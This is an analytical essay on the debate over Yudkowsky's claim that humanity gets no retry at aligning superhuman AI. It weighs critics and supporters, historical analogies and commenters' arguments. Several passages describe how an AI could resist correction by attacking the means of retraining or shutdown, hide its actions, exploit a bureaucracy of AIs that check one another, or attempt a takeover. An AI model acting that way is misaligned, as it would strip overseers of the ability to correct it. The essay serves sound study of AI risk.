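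The comments also suggest why qualifications tend to drop out of writing for the public. Another participant argued that AIs about as capable as people might exist for several years before much stronger ones, and that researchers could study them and use them in alignment research. This participant thought three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Someone who had helped edit the document replied that a brief introduction had no room for every intermediate case, and that the outcome would probably be the same anyway. Another defender of the document feared that readers would think clever people somewhere had the problem under control. That worry is reasonable, but the document could have added in a few words that experience with weaker AIs will probably be too little or of the wrong kind.

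MIRI concludes that nobody should build a superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it will not destroy humanity. This conclusion does not need the strong reading, because the weak reading and the transfer premise would support it if failure is likely enough. The strong reading would make it harder to see how the ban could ever end. If experiments on weaker systems taught nothing, the consensus would have to rest on a theory that, according to the document, people can test only once, by running the dangerous system.

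### "Anything" or "enough"

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano's first listed disagreement was that Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano agreed with the first claim but rejected the second, noting that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures to study, unmet standards for understanding the inside of AI models, and open theoretical questions.

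Christiano did not think experiments would settle everything. In his list of agreements, he accepted that people will have to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. Sam Marks, commenting on the post, made a milder version of Christiano's complaint about Yudkowsky, writing that the talk of a first critical try downplays the importance of trial and error on non-critical attempts.

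The argument resumed in 2026 under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, in which Yudkowsky complains at length that people misstate the claim. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, collected four quotations as examples of what Yudkowsky was arguing against. They came from Christiano, Marks, Joe Carlsmith and Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. Habryka added in a footnote that he thought all four misrepresented the essay's central point, though some also made valid points.

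A commenter gave the clearest version of this complaint, arguing that Yudkowsky has always asked whether people can learn enough before the critical try, and that Christiano replaced "enough" with "anything". In the commenter's analogy, Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob answers that she is downplaying how selling paintings helps to pay rent. Alice already knows that it helps and is asking whether the money will cover the rent. But the commenter concedes that one can read Yudkowsky as making the stronger claim, and that his earlier wording may have made that reading harder to rule out.

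Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, was surprised by Habryka's charge. He thought all four people accepted that there would be a first critical try and were saying that people could learn from experiments before it. In that case, they had to be disagreeing about how much would carry over to the dangerous systems, and he saw nothing in the essay that could settle that. After further explanation, he agreed that Christiano and Marks would be misrepresenting the 2026 essay if they had been replying to it, but they were replying to *AGI Ruin*. He thought Yudkowsky does not equivocate much in the literal words of that text but perhaps does in his emphasis. Greenblatt's impression was that Yudkowsky often goes from saying there is no retry to claiming that it is very hard to learn *much* beforehand. Greenblatt added that the second claim might be true but does not follow from the first.

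Marks replied that his comment came from private notes he had made as a mathematics graduate student. He then restated his view that Yudkowsky often describes how work on weaker AIs could fail to help but seldom engages with the best reasons for expecting it to help. An essay showing that people can in principle prepare for a critical try did not change his mind, because he had never doubted that they could. He was puzzled that people were debating whether he had misunderstood, since correcting the supposed misunderstanding would not change his opinion.

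Another commenter checked the quotations against the 2022 text and graded how much of a strawman each one was. The commenter gave Christiano's "25% strawman", for mild exaggeration, and the other three zero. The commenter thought that Marks had summarised *AGI Ruin* accurately, that Carlsmith was clarifying a concept, and that Shlegeris was simply disagreeing. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky says in point 3 that people can gather information, but not that it will teach them anything about aligning a lethally dangerous AI. His comments on this later in the list are extremely negative.

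Christiano overstated Yudkowsky's view, judging by the wording of *AGI Ruin*. Christiano's "anything" is too strong, because Yudkowsky says that people can gather all sorts of information beforehand and that provoking problems early would help to some extent. Greenblatt's "much" would have been accurate, and it would still have supported the complaint that the lack of a retry does not show how much people can learn.

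Calling Christiano's charge of equivocation a misrepresentation of Yudkowsky's whole argument goes too far. Habryka said it would have been good form for critics to grant that Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try and then explain why they are more hopeful. Christiano comes close to this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, where he says right after making the charge that he agrees alignment must work on the first critical try. Habryka replied that an accusation of equivocation still fails to give Yudkowsky credit for being right. But Christiano also answers the transfer argument in separate items, where he disputes that AI training involves a sudden jump in intelligence and says that researchers can study deceptive AI in advance. He would have had no reason to write those items if he had overlooked the question of "enough".

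The case against Marks is weaker still, because his claim was about emphasis. One of his critics replied that NASA's work does not get easier without experiments, so saying that trial and error is insufficient is different from saying that it is unimportant. That is logically correct, but in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky devotes half a sentence of point 3 to what people can learn from weaker systems and several whole points to why it may not help. It is fair to call that downplaying, although he might be right to do it. Habryka admitted that he had not read Carlsmith's essay for some time and was not confident of the charge against it.

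Christiano also accused Yudkowsky of equivocating often, not just in one text. The passage on retries in the Bankless interview gives this accusation some support, since a listener could take both claims from it at once. MIRI's sentences about the board game and the lack of prior experience come closer to the claim that Christiano rejected. But neither source is good evidence of what Yudkowsky had been saying by June 2022, and he only reviewed MIRI's document. He does not equivocate in *AGI Ruin* itself, where he makes the two claims in different places and in different words, and gives separate reasons for the second.

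Habryka thought that *Irretrievability* should be welcome even to people who believe that Yudkowsky equivocated in the past. If Yudkowsky says that a first critical try means people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments, they can now quote his denial. By the same standard, MIRI should change its remark about the board game to say that people learn too little from such a test.

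## How critics misread the claim

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, posted on 4 May 2026, Yudkowsky objects to several misreadings besides the one about learning nothing beforehand. An imaginary French official in 1929 voices most of them in response to a warning that France will have only one chance to prepare for war with Germany. The official answers that French and German soldiers will clash many times, that France has the experience of the First World War, that the German army can't teleport into Paris, and that Russia might attack Germany and save France. He also suggests kidnapping a German infant, waiting until the child is old enough to know how Germany behaves but too young to think of lying, and asking him how to defeat it.

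People make similar replies about AI. Even the infant has a counterpart in AIs too weak to be dangerous, which many researchers hope will help them control stronger ones. None of these replies refutes the weak reading, though several are relevant to how likely the critical try is to fail.

### Two spacecraft and a war

After the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, NASA sent it an update over the radio link that its engineers had provided for repairs. The update was meant to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage, but it disrupted the pointing of the antenna, which ended contact and left the lander unable to receive a correction. The engineers worked out where the antenna might be pointing and tried to reach the lander there, but failed.

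Yudkowsky concludes that a repair channel counteracts the danger of an irreparable fault without removing it, just as wings keep an aeroplane up without making it weightless. If the channel breaks, the engineers are no better off than if they had never built it. For AI, the repair channel is people's ability to retrain a system or shut it down. The lander lost its antenna by accident, but an AI that wanted to avoid correction would have a reason to attack the channel.

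Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million, was probably destroyed by a leaking valve, not a failed repair. Yudkowsky imagines an enthusiast arguing before the launch that the mission is hardly new, because NASA has flown other probes, can test this one in a vacuum chamber and knows the laws of physics. He accepts that all of this helped. With less experience the probe would have failed sooner, and medieval alchemists could not have launched it at all. But none of it exposed the leak. The case is therefore evidence against complacency, but also against the strong reading, because preparation got the probe within three days of Mars.

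A former aerospace engineer in the comments gives a rough idea of how much familiarity helps. In the early years of cubesats, very small satellites that universities and others build from standard parts, about half never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to about a fifth. The engineer thinks it fell mostly because a few serious companies launched many copies of the same design and other builders could buy components that had already flown.

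Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along most of its borders in 1929. The forts had underground supply railways and air conditioning, and he thinks they would easily have held in the First World War. But the Line had a gap at the Ardennes forest. French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through the forest, and more probably a week, which was long enough to move troops into its path. In May 1940 the Germans crossed quickly, with enough aircraft overhead to keep French bombers away, and France fell. France could have survived losing any number of small battles, but after this defeat it had no chance to extend the Line.

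The imaginary official who points to the small battles commits what Yudkowsky calls a fallacy of composition, assuming that a whole must share a property of its parts. Yudkowsky also gives the example of a new athletic shoe company. Its founders can redesign a bad shoe many times, but they usually get only one chance at the company, because the investors run out of money or the staff lose hope. Similarly, a laboratory can retrain a chatbot that lies, but it doesn't follow that anyone could retrain an AI that had taken over.

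This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers that the whole is repeatable because parts of it are, but not of someone who says only that the repeatable parts make success more likely. For example, founders who have tested forty shoes are more likely to succeed with their company than founders who have tested none.

A commenter under the essay pointed out that Germany had only one try in 1940 too, and its plan worked very well. Another added that a single contest brings the odds closer to even. Suppose the stronger of two players wins 70 percent of games. The weaker player wins a single game 30 percent of the time but a best-of-five match only about 16 percent of the time, so having only one try can help the weaker side.

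The commenter who raised Germany's success mostly shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI, but thinks the danger comes instead from how much the real situation differs from the safe tests and how hard the task is. A country can win a war by making fewer bad mistakes than its enemy, while a spacecraft has to survive vacuum, radiation, heat and vibration whatever anyone else does. The three cases can't show whether alignment is more like the war or the spacecraft, because Yudkowsky picked them as examples of failure, and a list of moon landings would have given the opposite impression.

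Historians also describe the Maginot Line's purpose differently. In an excerpt in Syracuse University's *Allport Article on Persistent Myths about France’s Maginot Line* (2025), the historian Alan Allport explains that the French never expected the Line to defeat a German attack by itself. They built it to divert an attack from their industrial heartland towards Belgium, where their army could fight on a narrower front outside France. Allport says it did exactly this. The Germans never took it by frontal assault, and some garrisons held out until early July, weeks after the armistice. *The Maginot Line* (Varley, 2025) reviews a newer, less flattering history by Kevin Passmore. Passmore also rejects popular myths about the defeat, but he finds the Line's effectiveness was mixed and blames its problems on disagreements among politicians and soldiers.

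If Allport is right, Yudkowsky shouldn't use the Line as an example of something that failed under load. His point about the war still holds, and may even be stronger, since the fortifications worked as intended and France still lost. A commenter who raised the same historical objection adds that French planners wanted one decisive battle instead of years of attrition, and did not expect Germany to occupy Paris permanently. In that case, they made a critical try without realising how much they stood to lose. France eventually recovered because it had allies that Germany had not conquered, but humanity would have no such allies if alignment failed.

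### "We have already had many tries"

Some critics say that people have had many tries at aligning AI and will have many more. They argue that existing systems are already fairly general but far too weak to overpower humanity, and that each generation is only somewhat stronger than the one before. They would rather call a system that overpowers humanity a "last try" than a first one. They also expect AIs to do much of the work of building that system, so the try might not be humanity's.

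On the weak reading, "first" means the first attempt whose failure would rule out another, however many harmless attempts came before it. Suppose a climber who has been up a cliff a hundred times with a rope now goes up without one. This is the first climb on which a fall would be fatal, but it will be the last only if the climber falls. Calling the first dangerous AI the "last try" has the same drawback, because if that system turns out to be aligned, people or their AIs will build others. Kokotajlo expects several of those to be critical tries as well.

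The critics are right that "first try" makes people sound like beginners. Climbing a cliff a hundred times with a rope is excellent practice for climbing it without one, because the cliff stays the same, although the climber may be more nervous. Someone who expects many informative tries with AI is similarly arguing that those tries will prepare people for the dangerous one. That might be a good argument against the transfer premise, but a failure on the dangerous try would still be permanent.

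The weak reading doesn't depend on whether people or AIs do the work, but the critical try is harder to identify if AIs do it. Greenblatt, commenting on the essay, says that most of the hope lies in handing safety research over to AIs. He lists three things one could call the first critical try: the handover as a whole, the first moment when AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that the trusted AIs eventually build. He thinks most of the problem is handing over to AIs that will do a good job and avoiding a takeover before then, a view that is compatible with the weak reading.

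The critics also consider whether "one try" means that people won't be able to give up AI once they have adopted it widely. They reply that the same is true of electricity and the internet. That is correct, but people can still replace faulty wiring without giving up electricity. The weak reading is about failures after which nobody could make repairs.

### "Progress is gradual" and "takeover would not be instant"

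One participant, drawing on forecasting research, argued that people can usually learn something from similar cases, so we should assume by default that there won't be a sudden, uncontrollable jump, and anyone who expects one needs to argue for it. This is sensible advice about forecasts, but the weak reading doesn't require a jump. Yudkowsky gives the example of the German invasion of France, in which battalions crossed the border one after another and France still couldn't rebuild the Maginot Line between the first and the second.

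Another commenter asked whether AI might be different in this respect. Fortifications take years to build and an invasion takes days, but trouble with AI might develop slowly enough that a worldwide ban on training the most advanced models would still work after the trouble had begun. This is the best version of the objection, because gradual progress helps if people can correct a problem faster than it grows.

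A third commenter frames the comparison in terms of control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. The outcome depends on how fast the system drifts and how fast someone can correct it. Nobody could correct Viking 1 after its antenna turned away from Earth. With Mars Observer, nobody noticed the drift. France expected the Germans to advance more slowly than they did and its own army to respond more quickly. An AI could both speed up the drift and slow down the correction by acting faster than people can respond, hiding what it is doing, or interfering with the means of correction.

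Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI becomes impossible to stop four years after the first unmistakable sign of trouble, and that governments need two years to agree on a ban and enforce it. Gradual progress might then save everyone. But if AI became impossible to stop just six months after that sign, the ban would come too late, even if each month's models were only slightly better than the last. So gradual progress is reassuring only if one also knows how long a remedy would take.

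Some people who expected slow progress may also have become less sure of it. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports a conversation in which Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40 percent. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This is a second-hand report of a single remark, but Christiano is one of the best-known defenders of the gradual view.

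Critics also complain that the first-try claim assumes an instant takeover, often because of one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which an AI orders DNA by email and tricks someone into mixing the ingredients for microscopic machines. They argue that no intelligence could design such machines without many rounds of experiment. They may well be right about the biology, but the first-try claim concerns how many tries humanity gets, not how many the AI needs. If an AI spent two years on secret experiments and then took over, people would have had two years to catch it, but they would have no more of a second chance than if the takeover had taken an afternoon.

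A commenter on the essay asked whether an AI that tried to take over would also get only one try, in which case it would probably fail for the same reasons that people might fail at alignment. Someone replied that an adult who plays a single game of chess against a baby has only one try but nothing to worry about. The first commenter answered that human society is far less predictable than a chessboard, and that the first AI to attempt a takeover would have no data on how people respond to one. Another commenter thought that AIs might get between ten and a thousand attempts. An AI whose plan failed without anyone noticing could try again.

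Humanity might not survive even an incompetent takeover attempt by an AI. One reply describes an AI that kills everyone with an engineered virus and then finds that it can't keep itself running. The participant who raised the question was more worried about early attempts that fail harmlessly, which are useful to people only if people learn more from them than AIs do. Companies might cover them up or treat them as ordinary security incidents, and decision-makers might conclude that such AIs are not very dangerous while later AIs learned from the mistakes.

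### "It demands a perfect theory without experiments"

The belief that Yudkowsky wants a perfect theory before anyone experiments probably comes partly from MIRI's history. In a footnote to the essay, he says that MIRI occasionally published papers with mathematics in them around 2015, and that people mistook these for an attempt to prove AI safe. He denies having believed that mathematics could do this. He gives part of his reason in his account of Mars Observer. A statistical guarantee from tests holds only if the real conditions match the test conditions, and a probe in flight meets conditions its builders never tested. If anything, the first-try claim is a reason not to rely on mathematical guarantees alone.

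One commenter defended the misreading as understandable, citing a 2021 statement on MIRI's website. Someone who evidently had a say over the website replied that the statement worded a true idea poorly and would have been taken down if it had still been there. The commenter later admitted confusing pessimists about alignment with a separate group who do want to build provably safe AI. The misreading was wrong about Yudkowsky, but seeing why took some knowledge of the field.

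People who want a large role for proof don't necessarily reject experiments. One commenter thinks that at least a critical core of a superintelligence's code should exactly match a mathematical model and be formally verified. The commenter compares this to cryptography, where people prove a protocol secure under certain assumptions and then must work hard to ensure those assumptions hold in practice. The commenter also says that any sane project would run experiments and would need theory to interpret them.

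Yudkowsky does ask for far more understanding than anyone has now. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to build a contagious virus that stops people ageing. The engineer can't begin, because those methods start from a design that should work according to well-understood science, then use checking and simulation to stop surprises from spoiling it. Nobody has such a design for the virus, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody has one for a safe superintelligence either.

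He compares AI companies to alchemists, who had many observations and recipes but could not predict what a new recipe would do. In another footnote he offers metallurgy as a more polite comparison. Metallurgists before the twentieth century mixed, heated and cooled their alloys and recorded what worked, without understanding the crystal structures that made the alloys strong. This example suggests that people can make a lot of progress without a theory. But metallurgists could melt down a bad alloy and start again, so the example doesn't settle how much theory people need for a critical try.

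One commenter describes the remaining disagreement well, saying that Yudkowsky thinks good theory would help a lot with the critical try and experiments without it would not help much. Someone else could believe the opposite without misrepresenting him. A defender of the essay replied that the essay was about the lack of a retry, not about theory. That is true of the claim itself, but critics can fairly respond to his wider position too, as long as they don't present their response as refuting the claim.

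### "Several AIs would check one another" and "some mistakes are survivable"

A plan to have several superintelligences restrain one another still involves a critical try, and in a footnote to the essay Yudkowsky explains why he expects it to fail. He argues that superintelligences nobody knew how to align would negotiate until hardly any could gain without another losing. He sees no reason the bargain would spare the Earth or its sunlight, since the AIs could collectively gain more by using them. He compares the plan to hoping that several poisons will neutralise one another. His argument is about the plan's chance of success, so someone could reject it and still accept the weak reading.

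A more modest proposal in the comments uses AIs that are individually not much better than people. Some would do research while others checked it, debated it and watched for trouble. The commenter describing it notes that organisations sometimes achieve far more than any of their members could. No single engineer could have designed every part of the Apollo missions, even with centuries to do it. But a hundred strong Go players would probably not play much better together than the world champion. Whether the proposal could produce excellent alignment research therefore depends on how far a group can outperform its best member at that kind of work.

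The same commenter sees how the arrangement could backfire. It might catch every small failure until one of the AIs became clever enough to exploit the whole system. By then people would trust whatever the system approved, and the AI would have a large bureaucracy to hide its actions in. The arrangement would have postponed failures until they were more likely to be fatal. Still, if it reliably caught individual AIs, it would make many otherwise critical failures survivable.

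Other critics point out that many mistakes with a superintelligence would not kill everyone. Yudkowsky replies that of course people can imagine a less severe error. A French general could likewise have imagined a mistake in building the Maginot Line that would not have lost France the war. The weak reading is about failures that are severe enough, so a list of milder ones doesn't refute it.

The risk depends heavily on what proportion of failures are severe. If alignment failed half the time and only one failure in ten were fatal, the risk would be 5 percent rather than 50. The commenter who distinguished scheming from milder faults such as reward gaming considers this proportion one of the main points of disagreement.

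Survivable mistakes would also be worth learning from. One commenter suggests stopping at roughly human-level AI, where a serious failure might produce something like a competent, self-aware computer virus or a new criminal organisation. That would be bad enough to act as a warning without wiping anyone out as a species. The commenter lists what this would require:

- Every major country, including China, would have to be able and willing to pause.
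- People would have to judge correctly that they could deal with the resulting problems.
- They would need to know how far away the stopping point was.
- AIs that escaped would have to be unable to obtain the computing power and research skill to improve themselves beyond it.

The French commanders made a judgement of the second kind about the Ardennes, and they were wrong by a matter of days.

### What "one-shot" means to other people

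Some of the confusion may come from Yudkowsky's use of the word "one-shot", which has several meanings. As a commenter explains, one-shot learning in machine learning means that a model gets a new kind of task right after seeing a single example. "Zero-shot" means with no examples, and "few-shot" means with a few. In video game slang, to "one-shot" a player is to defeat them with a single blow, and people now also use the word for someone whose life changes completely after one experience.

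Programmers use "one-shot" in yet another sense, to mean producing a whole program from a single prompt. Hanselman (2026), in *The danger of glamourizing one shots*, complains about people who judge AI coding tools by whether they can do this. When someone boasts that a model "one-shotted" Minecraft, he says, the name replaces much of the detailed description the prompt would otherwise need. He suggests asking for the same game without using its name. In his view, real programming involves making vague ideas specific and keeping a system stable as it changes.

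Programmers call a program "one-shot" when nobody has improved it by trial and error. A programmer who hears that alignment is a one-shot problem could therefore reasonably think that it allows no iteration, which is the strong reading. The term also usually expresses admiration for what a model can do, whereas Yudkowsky uses it as a warning.

People in the discussion suggested alternative phrases, including "one chance", "make or break" and "ironman mode", a setting in some video games that stops players from returning to an earlier save. Yudkowsky's own suggestion is "the Irretrievability Problem", though he says he hasn't tried it yet. Another commenter prefers to talk about irreversibility, because people can often try again after a bad mistake but can't undo its effects. For example, a founder who has lost investors' money may start another company, but will find it harder to raise money.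 This is a useful point about startups, but Yudkowsky is making a stronger claim about AI, that nobody would be left to try again.

### Are the misreadings motivated?

Yudkowsky doesn't think the wording is the main problem. He says in the essay that members of Congress, their staff and national security professionals often understand him immediately, while people at AI companies, some AI researchers and groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, do not. He concludes that the people in this second group are making an effort to misunderstand, because the point would devastate their position if they let themselves understand it.

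The comparison between AI researchers and congressional staff doesn't show that the researchers misread Yudkowsky because they want to. Researchers are much more likely than staff to know the technical meanings of "one-shot", to have seen MIRI's mathematical papers, and to have spent years arguing about how much people can learn from weaker systems. All of this could lead them to misread him without wanting to. Yudkowsky also makes an exception for officials who have already heard misinterpretations, so an official who misunderstood him would not count against his explanation.

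The discussion contains better evidence for an innocent explanation. The participant whom Yudkowsky corrected about asteroids had misread "oneshotness" because of how Yudkowsky dismissed the official's appeal to experience from the First World War. After the correction, the participant remembered having agreed with Yudkowsky's definition all along. If a sympathetic reader who has just finished a long essay about the misunderstanding can misread the claim, hostile motives are not needed to explain why others do.

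Another commenter strongly objected to Yudkowsky's account of his critics' motives, at least as applied to the people Habryka had quoted. The commenter thought that most of them obviously understood the idea and had a real disagreement with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is. That seems right, at least for Christiano and Marks.

Yudkowsky has a stronger case about the companies. Kokotajlo expects people who are building powerful AI to be too optimistic about its safety, especially that of their own systems. Yudkowsky also says that anyone who took the warning seriously would be unlikely to end up running an AI company. This could be true even if no one deliberately misunderstood the warning. If he is right, the people in charge will tend to be optimists, but that doesn't show that a particular optimist has misunderstood the argument.

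A commenter recommends a test that the writer David Brin has proposed for public debates, in which each side must explain the other's argument to the other's satisfaction. A critic who answered the weak reading by saying that AI progress is gradual, and could not restate the claim after several explanations, would fit Yudkowsky's description, but one who could restate it and still expected the critical try to go well would only be disagreeing with him.

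People can also understand a warning and decide that acting on it would cost too much. Yudkowsky mentions Chernobyl as a reactor whose designers had a written theory of why it would not explode. According to a commenter, at least two people had separately calculated how this type of reactor could explode under the conditions in which it eventually did, and had described the danger in classified reports. The authorities thought the technical remedy too expensive for such a risk, so they used the manuals to forbid operators from letting the reactor get near those conditions. To obey, operators needed a figure that the control room did not display and that a computer in another building had to calculate.

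## How supporters overextend the claim

Even if nobody can repeat a failed critical try, it does not follow that failure is nearly certain, that alignment is impossible, that experiments are useless, that there will be only one critical try, or that AI is the only problem of this kind. Supporters draw some of these conclusions, while others are mostly ones that critics attribute to them.

### From no retry to near-certain failure

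In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), Yudkowsky writes that having only one shot is devastating to the optimists' position if one understands even slightly why there might be noteworthy engineering difficulties. But plenty of projects with noteworthy difficulties succeed. To conclude from the lack of a retry that failure is nearly certain, he also needs the premise that the difficulties are too great for any likely preparation to overcome.

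He does give reasons for believing this, saying that people who grasp a few of the basic obstacles will realise that nobody has ever done such a thing correctly at the first attempt. The obstacles he means include AIs that don't turn out as their trainers intended, plans by superhuman AIs that people can't anticipate, and distribution shift. He argues for distribution shift at some length, but for the other two he mainly refers readers to *AGI Ruin*. A reader who finishes the essay convinced that failure is nearly certain should check the arguments there, because neither the historical examples nor the difference between safe tests and the real situation can show by itself how likely failure is.

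The former aerospace engineer who described the early cubesat failures also suggests, using an estimate from ChatGPT, that about 60 percent of genuinely new rocket upper stages since the 1980s basically worked perfectly the first time. The engineer guesses that the rate would be 6 to 12 percent for clever engineers who gave no thought to what might go wrong. Neither group could repair a stage after launch, so the lack of a retry doesn't explain the difference.

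Several people accept the weak reading without concluding that failure is nearly certain. Habryka says humanity sometimes does get things right on the first critical try. He disagrees with Christiano's reasons for hope but admits he has no decisive answer to them. He thinks the lack of a retry is enough to show that the stakes are very high and the problem is at least substantially difficult. He also thinks most people in the field, even at the AI companies, already accept this. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, warns that the answers will come too late, but puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent.

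Kokotajlo finds it plausible that the companies have "no chance in hell" of keeping control if they race ahead as planned. He compares them to someone who learned to drive last week speeding through a foggy city in an unfamiliar car. But he wants to consider more of the counterarguments before concluding this, so he puts the chance that they lose control at 80 or 90 percent. His estimate of the overall danger is lower, because governments might agree on good rules before the companies carry out those plans.

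### From hard in practice to impossible in principle

Yudkowsky explicitly rejects this step in *AGI Ruin*, where he says he is not claiming that anything is impossible in principle. He complains that people lack the retries with which they could eventually solve alignment. If alignment were impossible, a hundred tries would be no better than one, and his emphasis on getting only one would make little sense.

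Some people believe that nobody could ever control a sufficiently advanced AI. One argument for this is that any control system could detect, predict and correct only a small part of what such an AI does to the world. This might be true, but it is a separate argument, and it would apply to later attempts as much as to the first.

In the discussion of the 2026 essay, supporters come closest to this step when they comment on what happens after the first success. One commenter says that people would have to keep reinventing safety after the first superintelligences, and that even the best self-stabilising systems people have built cope badly with random events. Another says it is much easier to build one AI that loves humanity than to ensure that a swarm of competing, loving AIs builds only loving successors forever. If each new generation of AIs brought a new risk of failure, and those risks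 didn't shrink quickly enough, failure would eventually be certain.

The missing premise is that the risks won't shrink quickly enough. Yudkowsky doesn't accept it, because he thinks a sufficiently capable AI could easily align the next one. Neither commenter quite says that alignment is impossible. The full step from "no retry" to "unsolvable" is therefore better described as one that critics attribute to supporters.

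Whether alignment is hard or impossible matters for policy. A pause in AI development could give people time to solve alignment if it is hard, but if it is impossible, only a permanent pause would help.

### From too few lessons to none

MIRI clearly took this step in 2025 when it claimed that people learn nothing from giving a candidate power in a board game. Yudkowsky comes close to it in 2026 with an analogy about a Greek city-state whose philosophers propose to find a trustworthy dictator by watching how a boy behaves. But the boy knows they are watching, bigger people hit him when he misbehaves, and he will have a different brain by the time he rules. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can test a future dictator in this way.

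He is right that the philosophers could not be confident in their choice. That is a good reason for the city not to appoint a dictator on such evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence worthless. To conclude that it does, he would have to assume that one important difference between the test and the real situation invalidates everything people learned from the test.

A commenter attributes a weaker premise to Yudkowsky, that one such difference is probably enough to be fatal. The commenter suggests that Shlegeris is more optimistic because he expects fewer important differences or thinks it would take more of them to cause disaster. Experiments could be valuable even on the view attributed to Yudkowsky. Suppose an AI has ten potentially fatal faults, and experiments allow its developers to correct nine. If they can't deal with the tenth, everyone dies despite the experiments. But if they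 can deal with it in some other way, such as by working out the theory, everyone survives only because the developers used experiments to correct the other nine.

Yudkowsky also expects optimists to argue for more than they need to. He suggests they would have to argue that moving from safe AI to dangerous AI changes conditions less than moving a space probe from the laboratory to space, an argument he calls incredibly stupid. He is probably right that the change with AI will be larger, but optimists can accept this and still argue that tests will reveal the fatal faults, or that people will notice the remaining ones in time.

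After talking with Habryka, one participant points out that someone can think alignment is very difficult, and that people won't solve it with the amount and quality of experimentation they are on course to get, and still think experiments are incredibly valuable. The participant would be shocked if Yudkowsky disagreed.

### From one critical try to only one

Yudkowsky summarizes the warning by saying that people "only get one real shot at real ASI". This is correct if they fail. A reader could easily assume that it is also correct if they succeed, and conclude that the danger will be over once people have aligned the first AI capable of killing everyone. Unlike the other four conclusions, this one is more optimistic than the weak reading. It follows only if success on the first critical try guarantees success on every later one.

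Marks expects a limited number of dangerous rounds, ending either in catastrophe or in a handover to AIs that will properly handle everything afterwards. A commenter objects that this treats the outcome as decided soon after the first superintelligence appears. But Marks allows for several rounds, so he isn't assuming that the first success settles everything.

Someone else asks Yudkowsky about the "country of geniuses in a data center" predicted by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and notes that those AIs might be aligned but still fail to align their successors. Yudkowsky replies that the possibility of later wars did not give France a second chance at the Maginot Line. He adds that these AIs might fall short of the level at which an AI can easily align the next one. He would still count it as a victory if they could keep the world stable and were wise enough to notice that they couldn't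 align their successors. So he doesn't believe the first success has to be the last critical try.

Kokotajlo, who expects several critical tries, describes how a later one might go wrong. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, runs war games in which people play company and government leaders. In several games, AIs slightly better than humans told their chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed to slow down. The executives overruled them, saying competitors would get ahead. Players may take risks that real executives would not, but the example shows that aligned AIs might not save a company that ignores them.

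Another commenter argues that a worldwide ban on advanced AI would also have to work on the first try. If the leading companies stopped work and the ban failed, someone worse might build a superintelligence before those companies could catch up. The commenter imagines North Korean hackers building one by secretly linking the graphics chips of video game players around the world, or Russian programmers building one on ordinary processors. The commenter would rather take the chance with a moderately responsible company than with a weak ban.

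A ban can survive some violations, because governments could discover a secret project and tighten the rules before it finished. But if they discovered the project only when a dangerous superintelligence was already running, they would have no chance to improve the ban. Anyone who argues for a ban because people get only one try at alignment should therefore explain why the ban is more likely to work than that one try.

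### From a real difficulty to one found only in AI

Supporters don't seem to make this mistake often, though critics attribute it to them. A commenter who admitted not having read the 2026 essay objected that civilisation has always been a one-shot contest against destruction, citing Rome and several European empires, and concluded that AI was not special. Someone replied that AI and the decline of a civilisation could both be one-shot problems.

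Yudkowsky says that much of ordinary life offers no second chance, including most startups and important conversations. Asked about threats to humanity other than AI, he says that genetic engineering on a mass scale could also offer no second chance, as could a runaway release of methane that made the Earth like Venus.

The unprecedented part, in his view, is having to anticipate a mind much cleverer than one's own. Kokotajlo also sees a huge difference between alignment and almost every other field of engineering, but his reason is evaluation awareness. Both claims are about how hard it is to prepare for the critical try. Someone who concluded that alignment is the only problem without a retry would be assuming that every other kind of failure is recoverable, which is false. They might also ignore useful evidence about how people have managed when they had only one chance.

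One reader thought these ordinary comparisons weakened the warning, because so much of politics, including construction projects and certain laws, is one-shot in the same sense. But the comparisons show only that a lack of retries is common, not that the losses are similar, since a country can survive a bad law and eventually replace it.

### The charge of motte and bailey

Supporters overextend the claim when they make what philosophers call a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone advances a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenge is over. Here the modest claim is that nobody can repeat a failed critical try, and the bold one is that humanity will almost certainly fail if it builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

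A commenter on the 2026 essay guessed how the critics Habryka had quoted would see it. They would think that Yudkowsky makes few firm claims and uses historical analogies to show that a problem can be very hard even if it has the reassuring features people see in AI. They would also think that saying AI safety *could* be incredibly hard is far less extreme than what he actually believes. A defender of the essay agreed that this was a legitimate concern but urged critics not to reject the modest claim along with the bold one.

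One reply to the charge is that Yudkowsky argues for the bold claim elsewhere. On this account, he suspected about two decades ago that AI safety could be incredibly hard, spent a long time checking, and has since set out his reasons. The 2026 essay is only about the lack of a retry. The commenter who raised the charge accepted this but pointed out that it also defends the critics, who may have been responding to everything he has written. If so, they did not misrepresent him by attributing the bold claim to him.

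When someone said that critics could accept the narrow point without conceding any major argument, Yudkowsky answered that accepting it does more or less concede the major argument to a wise engineer. His essay describes wise engineers as people who know which projects are far beyond their ability. For example, a nuclear engineer would refuse to build a reactor in which plain water was the only neutron absorber.

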